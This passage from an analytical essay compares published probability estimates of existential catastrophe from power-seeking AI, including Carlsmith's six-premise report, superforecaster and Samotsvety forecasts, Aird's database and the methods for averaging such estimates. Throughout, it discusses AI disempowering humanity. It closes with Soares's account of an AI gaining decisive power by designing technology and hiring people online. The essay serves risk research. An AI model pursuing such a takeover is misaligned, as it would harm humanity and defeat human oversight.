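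Soares's list of requirements for survival could have the same fault, because the requirements are also correlated. A society competent enough to coordinate on AI is more likely to have competent research teams. Soares accepts this and says the chance of survival must be higher than the product of the separate chances. He still puts the chance of ruin above 90% because he thinks society's competence is too low, citing the response to COVID-19 as evidence of how badly governments handle such problems. He and Carlsmith therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about how competent people will be and what happens when they fall short.

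### Products and direct judgments

One way to test whether multiplication understates the risk is to ask for a direct estimate of the total and compare it with the product. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was about one and a half times his product. Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, and he later said this was surprisingly small and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the long chain of steps had lowered his number, even if the argument does need all of them, and Carlsmith said he was too.

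The other reviews are less useful for this test. Nine reviewers gave a number for all six premises, and eight of them, including Garfinkel, stated a total equal or very close to the product. Most of them probably multiplied, and a total calculated from the premises cannot show whether the numbers given for those premises are too low.

A gap does not show which number is wrong, either. Direct judgments can also be biased by the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more likely than one of the claims it contains. Garfinkel's "couple of percent" could have been too high because the story was familiar. Bates's survey also asked for both figures and found a smaller gap, with a direct estimate of 23.2% and a product of 18.7%.

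### The Good Judgment project

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, ran a larger test in 2022 and 2023. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project. When FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took it over and recommended a $231,000 contract to cover reviews of Carlsmith's report and separate forecasts about AGI.

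In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them labelled as AI experts, worked alone to fill in nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and change their answers, and where other superforecasters joined in. A last round of updates followed in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

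| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, working alone, 2022 | Median after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures above | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

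After discussion, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that APS systems are feasible, in demand and hard to align by 2070, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They put the chance that such systems do a trillion dollars of damage at about 10%, close to his 14%. Almost all of the disagreement is about whether people would then regain control. Carlsmith expected 40% of these failures to end in permanent disempowerment, and the superforecasters expected 5%.

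The forecasters also gave only 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, and was less willing to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

#### The question about the fallacy

Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy to the form. It explained that forecasters might fail to condition on earlier premises, miss correlations or avoid extreme probabilities even when they are warranted. It then asked whether the product of a forecaster's probabilities differed significantly from the overall probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

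In the May 2023 results, the stated total is about five times the product, which is consistent with multiplication understating the risk. In the 2022 answers, however, the stated total is only about a third of the product. The May 2023 figures are also medians of separate questions, and different people may have supplied them. The stated total of 1% is higher than the 0.5% chance of disempowerment implied by the other medians, even though every catastrophe in the question involves disempowerment. No one could consistently hold all of these estimates, so the gap is weak evidence of how anyone reasoned.

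The individual answers are more informative. Thirteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a total that matches the product of their own six probabilities, allowing for rounding. Four cannot be compared, because they skipped a premise, gave a limit or a pair of alternatives instead of a total, or answered for two definitions of strategic awareness. That leaves four people whose totals clearly differ from their products:

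- 5%, with a product of 0.007%
- 15%, with a product of 0.4%
- 5%, with a product of 2.8%
- 12%, with a product of 16%

Three of the four totals are higher than the product, as we would expect if multiplication understates the risk. The two largest gaps probably have a simpler explanation. In both cases, the total equals the forecaster's number for disempowerment (5% and 15%). These forecasters may have given the overall chance of disempowerment rather than its chance given the earlier premises, much as Anonymous 2 may have misread the catastrophe premise. This would be the first of Yudkowsky's errors, failing to condition. An organiser could catch such a misreading by showing forecasters the product of their answers and asking whether they believe it.

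Some answers were also hard to record. Good Judgment's original data listed one forecaster at 0.01% on several questions where Carlsmith thought the written review supported answers such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer. Another forecaster gave a total of "20% or around 0%". How such answers are recorded would heavily affect a geometric average but hardly change a median.

#### The forecast without premises

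The superforecasters also estimated the risk without using the six premises. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with their 1% for a catastrophe by 2070. The longer period could easily account for the difference, so these answers don't show that using the premises understated the risk by much.

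Their timelines are harder to reconcile. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice the figure for AGI. Carlsmith pointed out that the definitions differ, so the estimates could both be right, but he was not sure the difference justified such a large gap.

#### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he did not know how far to trust superforecasters' numbers, given without reasoning, on questions about events this far off, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk is lower than he does. If he expected this disagreement, it gave him little new information.

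He accepted that consistency required him to lower his estimate somewhat, because if the superforecasters' estimates had been higher than his, he would have raised his own or become more confident in his view. He also conceded that good forecasters may be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves. Their written arguments might not show this skill, which is a reason to take their estimates more seriously than their arguments.

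### The Samotsvety forecasts

Samotsvety, a small forecasting team that Lifland helped start, gave much higher estimates in 2022. Most members had read Carlsmith's report, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost all members seemed to give at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave at least 10%.

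The team's best-known figure is a 25% probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe happens before anyone builds APS systems. Eleven people gave answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers, converted the rest to odds and took their geometric mean.

This figure is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 1%, because it covers 30 more years, sets aside some of the ways in which the world could fail to reach APS systems, and counts takeovers whether or not they ruin the future. The closest comparison is between the two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI by 2070. Samotsvety gave 38% and the superforecasters gave 6%. Samotsvety's figure includes misuse and the superforecasters' does not, but Lifland guessed that misaligned takeover accounted for most of the 38%.

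Neither the 38% nor the 6% came from multiplying the probabilities of six premises, so multiplication cannot explain why two groups of skilled forecasters, both familiar with the same report, differ by a factor of six. The choice of forecasters probably explains more. Samotsvety had recruited some members through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that it leaned towards effective altruism. Among the five members who had not been highly engaged in that movement before they joined, the 38% drops to 23% and the 25% drops to 14%. Those numbers are still well above the superforecasters', but the five had spent weeks in discussion with the other six members, so their estimates are hardly independent.

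Lifland trusts Samotsvety's numbers more than a superforecaster average, and admits that he is biased. The group's members had done very well in forecasting competitions, but the questions resolved within months or a few years. Neither they nor the superforecasters have a record on questions like this one.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith's 5% estimate drew criticism again in 2025, long after he had dropped it. In a forum comment, Yudkowsky called it a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" and said that it allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, which companies were by then openly trying to do. Another commenter pointed out that the premise concerned strong incentives to build APS systems. This is a narrower claim, since other kinds of AI might turn out to be more useful by the time APS systems became feasible. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

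The commenter still agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy, because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. They would have given the premise 90% or perhaps 95%. Someone else offered to bet that even 90% was too low. A search of the report found little on what counted as a "strong" incentive, so the bet would have been hard to settle.

Raising the incentives premise from 80% to 100% moves Carlsmith's product only from 5.1% to 6.4%, so the heated argument over it mattered less than it seemed to. If timelines are also set to 100%, the product reaches about 10%. Critics who think the right answer is above 50% must also disagree with him about whether alignment is hard, whether deployed systems cause great damage and whether people can recover, and they need arguments on those points beyond naming the fallacy.

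In December 2025, Yudkowsky widened the complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He named Carlsmith's report as an example of poor thinking about ruin at Open Philanthropy and in effective altruism, and said that such poorly reasoned beliefs had controlled funding. He asked readers to correct him if he had the history wrong. One commenter agreed that the report's predictions had turned out poorly but doubted that it had been very influential inside the organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there and posts as lukeprog, has written that Open Philanthropy has no single institutional view on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. The evidence on whether the 5% estimate misdirected money is mostly people's recollections, and that question is separate from whether the method behind the estimate was mistaken.

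The method itself came up again in February 2026, when Harms replied to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, had listed five ways for humanity to escape:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- If it doesn't, better alignment methods do (70%).
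- If those fail too, a near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%).
- If nobody does, the systems still cannot defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He had conditioned each step on the failure of the earlier ones, and he noted that people also err by not multiplying when they should.

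Harms replied that calling an estimate conditional does not make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his uncertainty by taking an outside view of each step, judging it by how such things usually go. Harms thinks an outside view makes no sense deep inside a chain of assumptions, where the world is already unusual. He also listed disasters that the five steps omit, such as a slow loss of human influence through competition with AI. The steps also omit misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog had put at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment.

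The importance of Harms's main point depends on how strongly one failure predicts the next. Suppose that the failure of ordinary training is a sign that alignment is hard, so better methods work only 40% of the time instead of 70%. Suppose also that a society that has failed twice is less likely to react well to a near miss, and shuts the systems down 40% of the time instead of 60%. Together, these changes triple Bentham's Bulldog's estimate from 2.6% to 7.8% without adding or removing a stage, though he could reasonably reject both.

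## Collecting and combining published estimates

Most of the probabilities in circulation come from books, interviews and forum comments rather than from a survey or a chain of premises. Each person who gave one chose their own event and deadline. A reader has to find these figures and work out what each one refers to before averaging them.

### Aird's database

Michael Aird began publishing a collection of estimates in April 2020 because so many people relied on a single source, the 2008 conference survey. In the post announcing the database, Aird wrote that he expected people to rely in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years, on the estimates in Toby Ord's new book, *The Precipice*. If people anchor on one number and then publish their own estimates, later readers see several similar figures and mistake them for independent confirmation.

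Aird hoped that a wide range of estimates would "throw anchors in many directions", so that their effects would partly cancel out. The post began with a link to a blank version of the spreadsheet, for readers who wanted to write down their own numbers first. Aird had first posted on the forum less than four months earlier. Aird later found it "kind of crazy" that nobody had already made something so simple.

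The database groups estimates by cause, under headings such as AI, nuclear war and climate change, and has separate sheets for conditional probabilities and less extreme disasters. Aird last updated it on 1 May 2023, and kept the warnings about unclear events and non-independent estimators at the front. Under the same heading, some entries are about extinction and others about existential catastrophe, and the dates by which the event would happen also differ.

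One reader suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler's remark, "I now think we humans will be wiped out this century". Aird added the quotation but left the space for a number blank. Someone who says something will happen may mean that it is more than 50% likely, or only that people should give it more attention.

In May 2020 the AI section had nine entries, including these six from individuals, as Aird recorded them:

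| Estimator | Year | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" by 2120 | about 10% |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI that works against humans | about 5%, later about 9% |
| Paul Christiano | 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost because people fail to align AI | about 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | "AI-induced existential risk" | 50% |
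| James Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 0.05% |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2014 | Humanity not surviving AI | 33%, 40% or 50% |

Only Ord and Fodor gave a date by which the catastrophe would have to happen. Ord's 10% is one of his estimates for all the main existential risks, which he put at about one in six in total, so AI accounts for more than half of the total. He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. He discusses misuse of AI in the same chapter but does not make clear whether the 10% covers it. Aird could not tell, for example, whether "unaligned AI" included an AI that faithfully serves a dictator.

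Fodor's estimate, a reply to Ord's, is 200 times lower. It covers only one route to catastrophe, and Fodor asked readers not to take it very seriously, since its purpose was to show how much the two disagreed. Shah criticised some of Fodor's inputs and gave a much higher estimate.

Shah's 5% is Aird's interpretation of comments that Shah may not have meant literally. It was Shah's estimate before he took other people's views into account, and it apparently rose to 9% when he became more pessimistic about sudden jumps in AI progress. Christiano said he had made up his 10% and would give different numbers if asked again.

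In an interview, Armstrong first put the chance of survival at two thirds, then changed it to 50% for AI that is "actually superintelligent" and 60% for AI in general. The database also lists him as co-author of a 2015 report that gave a 0–10% chance of AI causing extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation within 100 years. A reader who saw only one of these entries could misjudge how pessimistic he is.

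### Making two entries comparable

The 2008 survey's median was 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100, and Ord gave 10% for a catastrophe by 2120. The 2008 figure covers 92 years and Ord's covers 100. The simplest way to adjust for this is to assume the risk is the same every year. If the chance of surviving 92 years is 95%, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.95<sup>100/92</sup>, or 94.6%, so the 2008 estimate becomes 5.4% per century.

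The two events still differ because Ord's includes catastrophes that people survive. If half of all AI catastrophes were extinctions, 5.4% for extinction would imply about 11% for catastrophe, and the two estimates would nearly agree. If nine in ten were extinctions, it would imply 6%. Neither source gives this fraction, so readers have to guess it, and their guess affects the comparison far more than the eight-year difference in deadlines.

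Assuming a constant yearly risk is reasonable for asteroids but poor for AI. Nobody could have built superintelligence in 2009, and the danger may be concentrated in the few years when AI first becomes able to take over. Comparing Ord's 10% with Carlsmith's original 5%, which has a deadline of 2070, therefore requires Ord's forecast of when AI will become dangerous. A constant risk gives Ord about 5% by 2070, the same as Carlsmith's estimate. But if Ord expected almost all of the danger to come before 2070, his figure for that year would be close to 10%, and if he expected it later, close to zero.

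Christiano and Ord both give 10%, but Christiano's figure is the average share of the future's value that people lose by failing to align AI. The probability of such a failure is also about 10% if it would destroy nearly everything of value, but 20% if it would destroy half on average. Converting Christiano's figure to a probability therefore requires an estimate of the average loss from a failure, which adjusting for dates cannot provide.

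### One number per person

In 2023, Christiano broke his view down into separate events, after he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and some people had misinterpreted them. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. His estimates were:

- 22% for an AI takeover, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, made up of 11% through takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war
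- 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of powerful AI, made up of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia

A list could accurately show 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% beside Christiano's name, depending on the question. None of these is exactly his probability of an existential catastrophe, which would be below 46% because he thought that some takeovers might not lead to a terrible future.

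Christiano also assumed in these figures that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. He advised against deferring to any of the numbers, and said that his answer to the same question might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

One commenter, whose own probability of a ruined future was 80–90%, had believed that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing Christiano's figure of 46%, the commenter concluded that the two of them disagreed less than they had thought.

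Another commenter gave 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind, 36% for a good outcome, and 33% for futures that fit none of these categories. A list of doom estimates would show only the 31%, and readers would assume that the other 69% was for a good outcome. If the unclassified 33% is excluded, doom makes up 46% of the remainder.

A blogger's list from March 2023 gave estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky, with 10–20% for Christiano, about 30% for the average person working in alignment and 35% for Lifland. It left out the details that usually get lost when estimates are collected, namely the events, the deadlines and the assumptions about what people will do. Christiano's range happens to include three of the five figures above and excludes the largest. Lifland's 35% matches the lower end of the 35–40% in his review of Carlsmith's report,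 which had a deadline of 2070. The 30% is probably from Bensinger's poll, where it could be an average for either question.

Such lists also favour people who are famous and willing to publish a number. The blogger pointed out that this one wrongly made it look as if everybody except Yudkowsky put the probability at 50% or below.

The lists can even rank people misleadingly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given 12% for doom, far below Christiano's 46%. But Buterin has also given at least 9% for human extinction by 2050, which is at least three quarters of his doom estimate, while Christiano's 20% for most people dying soon after powerful AI makes up at most 43% of his 46%. They differ much less about the chance of an early mass death than about the chance of a bad future.

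### Three ways to average

Someone who has collected comparable estimates can combine them with the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. For the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability *p* to odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root for *n* estimates, and convert the result back:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

*O* = (odds<sub>1</sub> × odds<sub>2</sub> × … × odds<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

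combined probability = *O* / (1 + *O*)

If two people give estimates of 1% and 50%, their odds are 1/99 and 1. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of their product, or about 0.10, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 9%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25.5%.

The conversion to odds is necessary for the combined probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe to add up to 100%. If one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives 99%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10% for catastrophe and also about 10% for no catastrophe. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 50% for each.

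The twelve totals in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* show how much the choice can matter. Two of them are bounds, so the calculations below use 0.001% for Anonymous 2's "below 0.001%" and 77% for Soares's "above 77%".

| Reviewers included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 17% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Without Thorstad | 18% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 20% | 6% | 7% |
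| Without Thorstad and Soares | 12% | 3% | 2.2% |

Across all twelve reviewers, the mean is 13 times the geometric mean of odds. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 85% of the mean, and changes to the lowest answers hardly affect it. If Thorstad's 0.00002% had been ten times lower, the mean would still be 17%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.1%. If Soares had said 97%, raising his odds about tenfold, the geometric mean of odds would rise to 1.5%.

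The geometric mean of odds therefore treats confidence in safety and confidence in disaster alike. But the reviewers' estimates were lopsided, with none near the 99.99998% chance of catastrophe needed to balance Thorstad's.

The geometric mean of odds also depends on the value entered for Anonymous 2. Entering 0.0001% instead of 0.001% lowers it to 1.1%. Entering 0.5%, the highest total that this reviewer's other answers would allow if the reviewer misread the last premise, raises it to 2.1%. The mean and the median do not change, to the nearest percentage point.

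Removing the two lowest answers raises the geometric mean of odds more than fivefold, so anyone who removes them needs a reason other than that they are low. Anonymous 2 may have misunderstood the question, which is a reason to remove that answer, but Thorstad explained his answers and apparently meant them. The last row of the table uses Lifland's procedure for the Samotsvety forecasts, which drops the highest and lowest answers and so at least does not favour either side.

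The choice of reviewers matters as much as these adjustments. The geometric mean of odds is 0.7% without the late reviews by Lifland and Levinstein, and including them almost doubles it.

#### The case for the geometric mean of odds

One argument for using the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether someone combines the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Evidence that triples the odds moves the two people at 1% and 50% to about 3% and 75%. The geometric mean of their odds also triples, just as it would if one person held the combined estimate and updated it by Bayes' rule.

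The mean lacks this property. Averaging the updated answers gives 39%, but updating the original average of 25.5% gives 51%. Defenders of the mean can reply that 51% is right. The more pessimistic person considered the evidence more likely in advance, so its arrival is a reason to give that person's answer more weight, and a plain average of the updated answers doesn't do this.

The geometric mean of odds has also done well in practice. On 847 settled Metaculus questions, its average error score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). The advantage is small, and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the type of average did. The test used only probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it provides no evidence about how to handle an answer like 0.00002%.

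#### The case for the mean

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds converts to a probability of 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is 5.5%.

The two averages can differ greatly when one estimate is extreme, and a single overconfident expert can make almost any risk look negligible under the geometric mean of odds. Suppose one surveyor says that a holiday flat has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which is low enough for a guest to stay the night. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is high enough that the guest should leave.

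Defenders of the geometric mean answer that well-calibrated experts would almost never disagree so much unless one of them knew something decisive. But among Carlsmith's reviewers, Soares's odds are about 17 million times Thorstad's, even though neither had information that the other could not look up.

Sometimes no average gives the right answer. Suppose a jack, a queen and a king are dealt to three players, one card each. The first player, who does not have the king, gives the third player a 50% chance of having it. The second player says 50% for the same reason. Anyone who hears both answers knows that the third player has the king, but any average of the two answers is 50%. The players' reasons contain information that is missing from their probabilities.

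Shared information causes the opposite problem. Suppose nine people would each have said 2% on their own, but move halfway towards Ord's 10% and publish 6%. The mean of all ten published figures is 6.4%, whereas the mean of the original opinions is 2.8%. Ord's view is counted in his own figure and again in the figures of everyone who deferred to him. An organiser should therefore ask for people's opinions before they adjust for what others think, as Shah did with his 5%.

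### Bates's survey and the 1.6% estimate

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that Alex Bates posted in 2022 under the name Froolow, combined estimates of separate premises into a headline figure of 1.6%, much lower than most people in the field gave. Bates, a health economist by background, wrote it for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15%, assuming someone builds AGI, and had named 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans.

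Forty-two readers of forums and blogs about AI risk filled in the survey, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but had no 2070 deadline. Respondents also assumed that AGI exists and gave a separate probability that nobody deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic. That last step removed misuse from the total.

Bates then built 5,000 imaginary forecasters. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions, possibly a different respondent each time, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

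Products come out low because one low answer sharply reduces the product and no high answer can raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100%, the highest possible, leaves the product at 1.3%. Bates argued that people who multiply typical answers overlook this, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The same survey supports very different totals, depending on the order of the calculations. Bates worked out several of them in reply to commenters:

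| Calculation | Total |
|---|---|
| Ask for the total directly, then average the answers | 23.2% |
| Average each question by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each question by the mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Resample the answers, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

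Almost every respondent thought the risk was higher than 1.6%. Bates took this as a sign that intuition fails when people multiply uncertain probabilities. Several readers thought the method was flawed instead.

#### Probabilities of probabilities

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there should be many civilisations. In it, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that earlier researchers had paid too much attention to the average number of civilisations and too little to the chance of zero. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

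That reasoning works for a number of civilisations, but not for a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%, the ordinary mean. One commenter made this point with Bates's own results, which gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%. The mean of the 5,000 products was about 9.7%, matching the third row of the table. For independent draws, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so resampling has no effect on it.

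Bates replied that the whole distribution matters more than any average, and gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder tells the owner that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk, and all others 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then either sell the house or stop worrying, because the right plan for a 10% risk suits neither case. Most critics accepted this as a reason to investigate, but it does not change the premium a fair insurer would charge before anyone finds out who did the wiring.

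#### Disagreement and uncertainty

The house example also assumes that the different risks correspond to some fact about the house, but in the survey they correspond to differences between respondents. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends entirely on luck, like a coin toss in 2040. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both answer 50%. Only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds, but the resampling method treats their answers identically.

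Bates's simulation would show no spread if everyone held the second view, since every answer would be 50%, but it would show a wide spread if respondents had no such worlds in mind and just disagreed. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore depends on the extra assumption that the proportion of people who give an answer is the probability that the answer is true.

#### Independent draws

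Mixing answers from different people also removes the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of two premises and a pessimist gives 90% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Resampling adds two hypothetical respondents who are each optimistic about one premise and pessimistic about the other. Their totals are both 9%, which lowers the mean to 25%.

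Bates's respondents showed some of this pattern. Ten of the 42 (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of those ten gave more than one, for a total of 19 such answers. If those 19 answers were spread at random over the imaginary forecasters, at least 37% of the forecasters would have one or more. Resampling therefore made low-risk worlds more common than the respondents' own answers did.

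Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when premises are correlated, and thought a better statistician could fix the problem. Reducing the premises to four by merging some made very low products rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. Extreme answers had a larger effect. When a reader asked about them, Bates reran the simulation without the lowest tenth, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

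The choice of model matters as well. The headline estimate equals the figure that Soares, in his objection to Carlsmith, gave for six noncommittal answers. Bates had found no other model with a probability for every step, and thought that people who believe there are many routes to disaster should publish such a model. He also narrowed some of the essay's claims to cover only catastrophes from out-of-control AI.

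In a 2023 follow-up, Bates reused the survey but put the respondents' estimate at 9.7%, the product of the means. Bates then asked whether people would solve alignment before a catastrophe. The median dates were between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, so a model that used only medians would always put alignment after the catastrophe. When Bates drew the dates at random from the answers, alignment sometimes came first, and the risk fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Here the spread of answers does affect the mean, because the result depends on which of two uncertain dates is earlier. However, the model assumes that people solve alignment all at once and so completely that the risk drops to zero, a definition Bates later considered too strict.

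## Tracing different totals to different accounts of how AI goes wrong

An average doesn't show the reasons behind the individual estimates. When a questionnaire asks about each premise separately, readers can recover some of those reasons by finding the premises on which two respondents differ most. These differences point to each respondent's account of how AI would or would not lead to catastrophe, on which they base their total.

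Equal totals can come from very different scenario models. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave 2%. Wallace expects no APS systems by 2070, but a disaster if misaligned ones do arrive. Anonymous 1 expects APS systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but expects people to catch the problems while they are small. Anonymous 1's higher answers on timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment would alone make the total 29 times Wallace's, but lower answers on the other three premises divide it by 22 (counting the premise Wallace left blank as 100%).

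### Dividing a gap into factors

The same comparison works for totals that are far apart. Lifland's 30% is about 58 times Aschenbrenner's 0.5%, and the product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 108 times Garfinkel's. The ratio between two products equals the six ratios between the corresponding answers, multiplied together.

| Premise | Lifland ÷ Aschenbrenner | Share of gap | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Share of gap |
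|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2.6 | 24% | 2.6 | 20% |
| Incentives | 1.1 | 3% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.9 | 16% | 5.0 | 34% |
| High-impact failures | 1.4 | 8% | 1.8 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 4.0 | 34% | 3.2 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1.9 | 16% | 1.3 | 6% |
| All six | 58 | | 108 | |

The shares use logarithms because multiplying factors adds their logarithms. For disempowerment in the first comparison, the share is log 4 / log 58 = 0.60 / 1.76, or 34%. A premise on which two people agree has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so its share is zero.

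On this measure, Lifland and Aschenbrenner disagree most about whether people could regain control after the first disasters, while Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagree most about whether alignment is hard. The reviews support this reading. Aschenbrenner wrote that his main disagreements with Carlsmith were about correcting failures and about whether a takeover would be a catastrophe. Garfinkel wrote that alignment difficulty was the most important premise on which he and Carlsmith differed.

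### Limits of the shares

The ranking depends on where the form divides the argument. Garfinkel found it hard to judge high-impact failures and disempowerment separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. He would have preferred to skip high-impact failures and estimate disempowerment directly. Merging the two gives a factor of 5.7 between him and Kokotajlo, more than the factor of 5 for alignment difficulty.

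Misreading a premise also distorts the share of the gap between two totals that is attributed to each premise. Aschenbrenner allowed for harmless takeovers twice. If he had done so only once, Lifland's total would be about 29 times his rather than 58 times, and almost none of the gap would come from the catastrophe premise.

Two people can also give similar probabilities for different outcomes. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, but said the vast majority of it was for systems that are only subtly misaligned. He and Lifland may therefore disagree about alignment by much more than the factor of 1.9 between their estimates.

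Kokotajlo and Carlsmith also disagree about timelines more than their 2070 estimates show. Kokotajlo's 77% is only 1.2 times Carlsmith's 65%, but Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50% chance of APS systems by 2030, and in a later exchange he read Carlsmith's answers as implying about 20%. Someone who expects these systems in 2030 also expects researchers to have much less time to prepare than someone who expects them in 2065. Part of a disagreement about dates can therefore appear in the estimates for alignment difficulty or disempowerment.

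The same factor can change two totals by very different numbers of percentage points. Swapping Aschenbrenner's and Lifland's timelines would raise Aschenbrenner's total from 0.5% to about 1.3% and lower Lifland's from 30% to about 12%. The shares also make differences between high probabilities look small. Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment is only 1.2 times Lifland's 80%, but Lifland thinks recovery is four times as likely (20% against 5%).

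### The accounts behind the numbers

#### Soares: a sudden gain in capability and an incompetent response

Soares's account starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, enough power for one AI system to overcome everyone else. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that whether a system can gain such power depends mainly on how well it thinks. A system that thinks well enough could design devastating technology and hire people over the internet to do the physical work.

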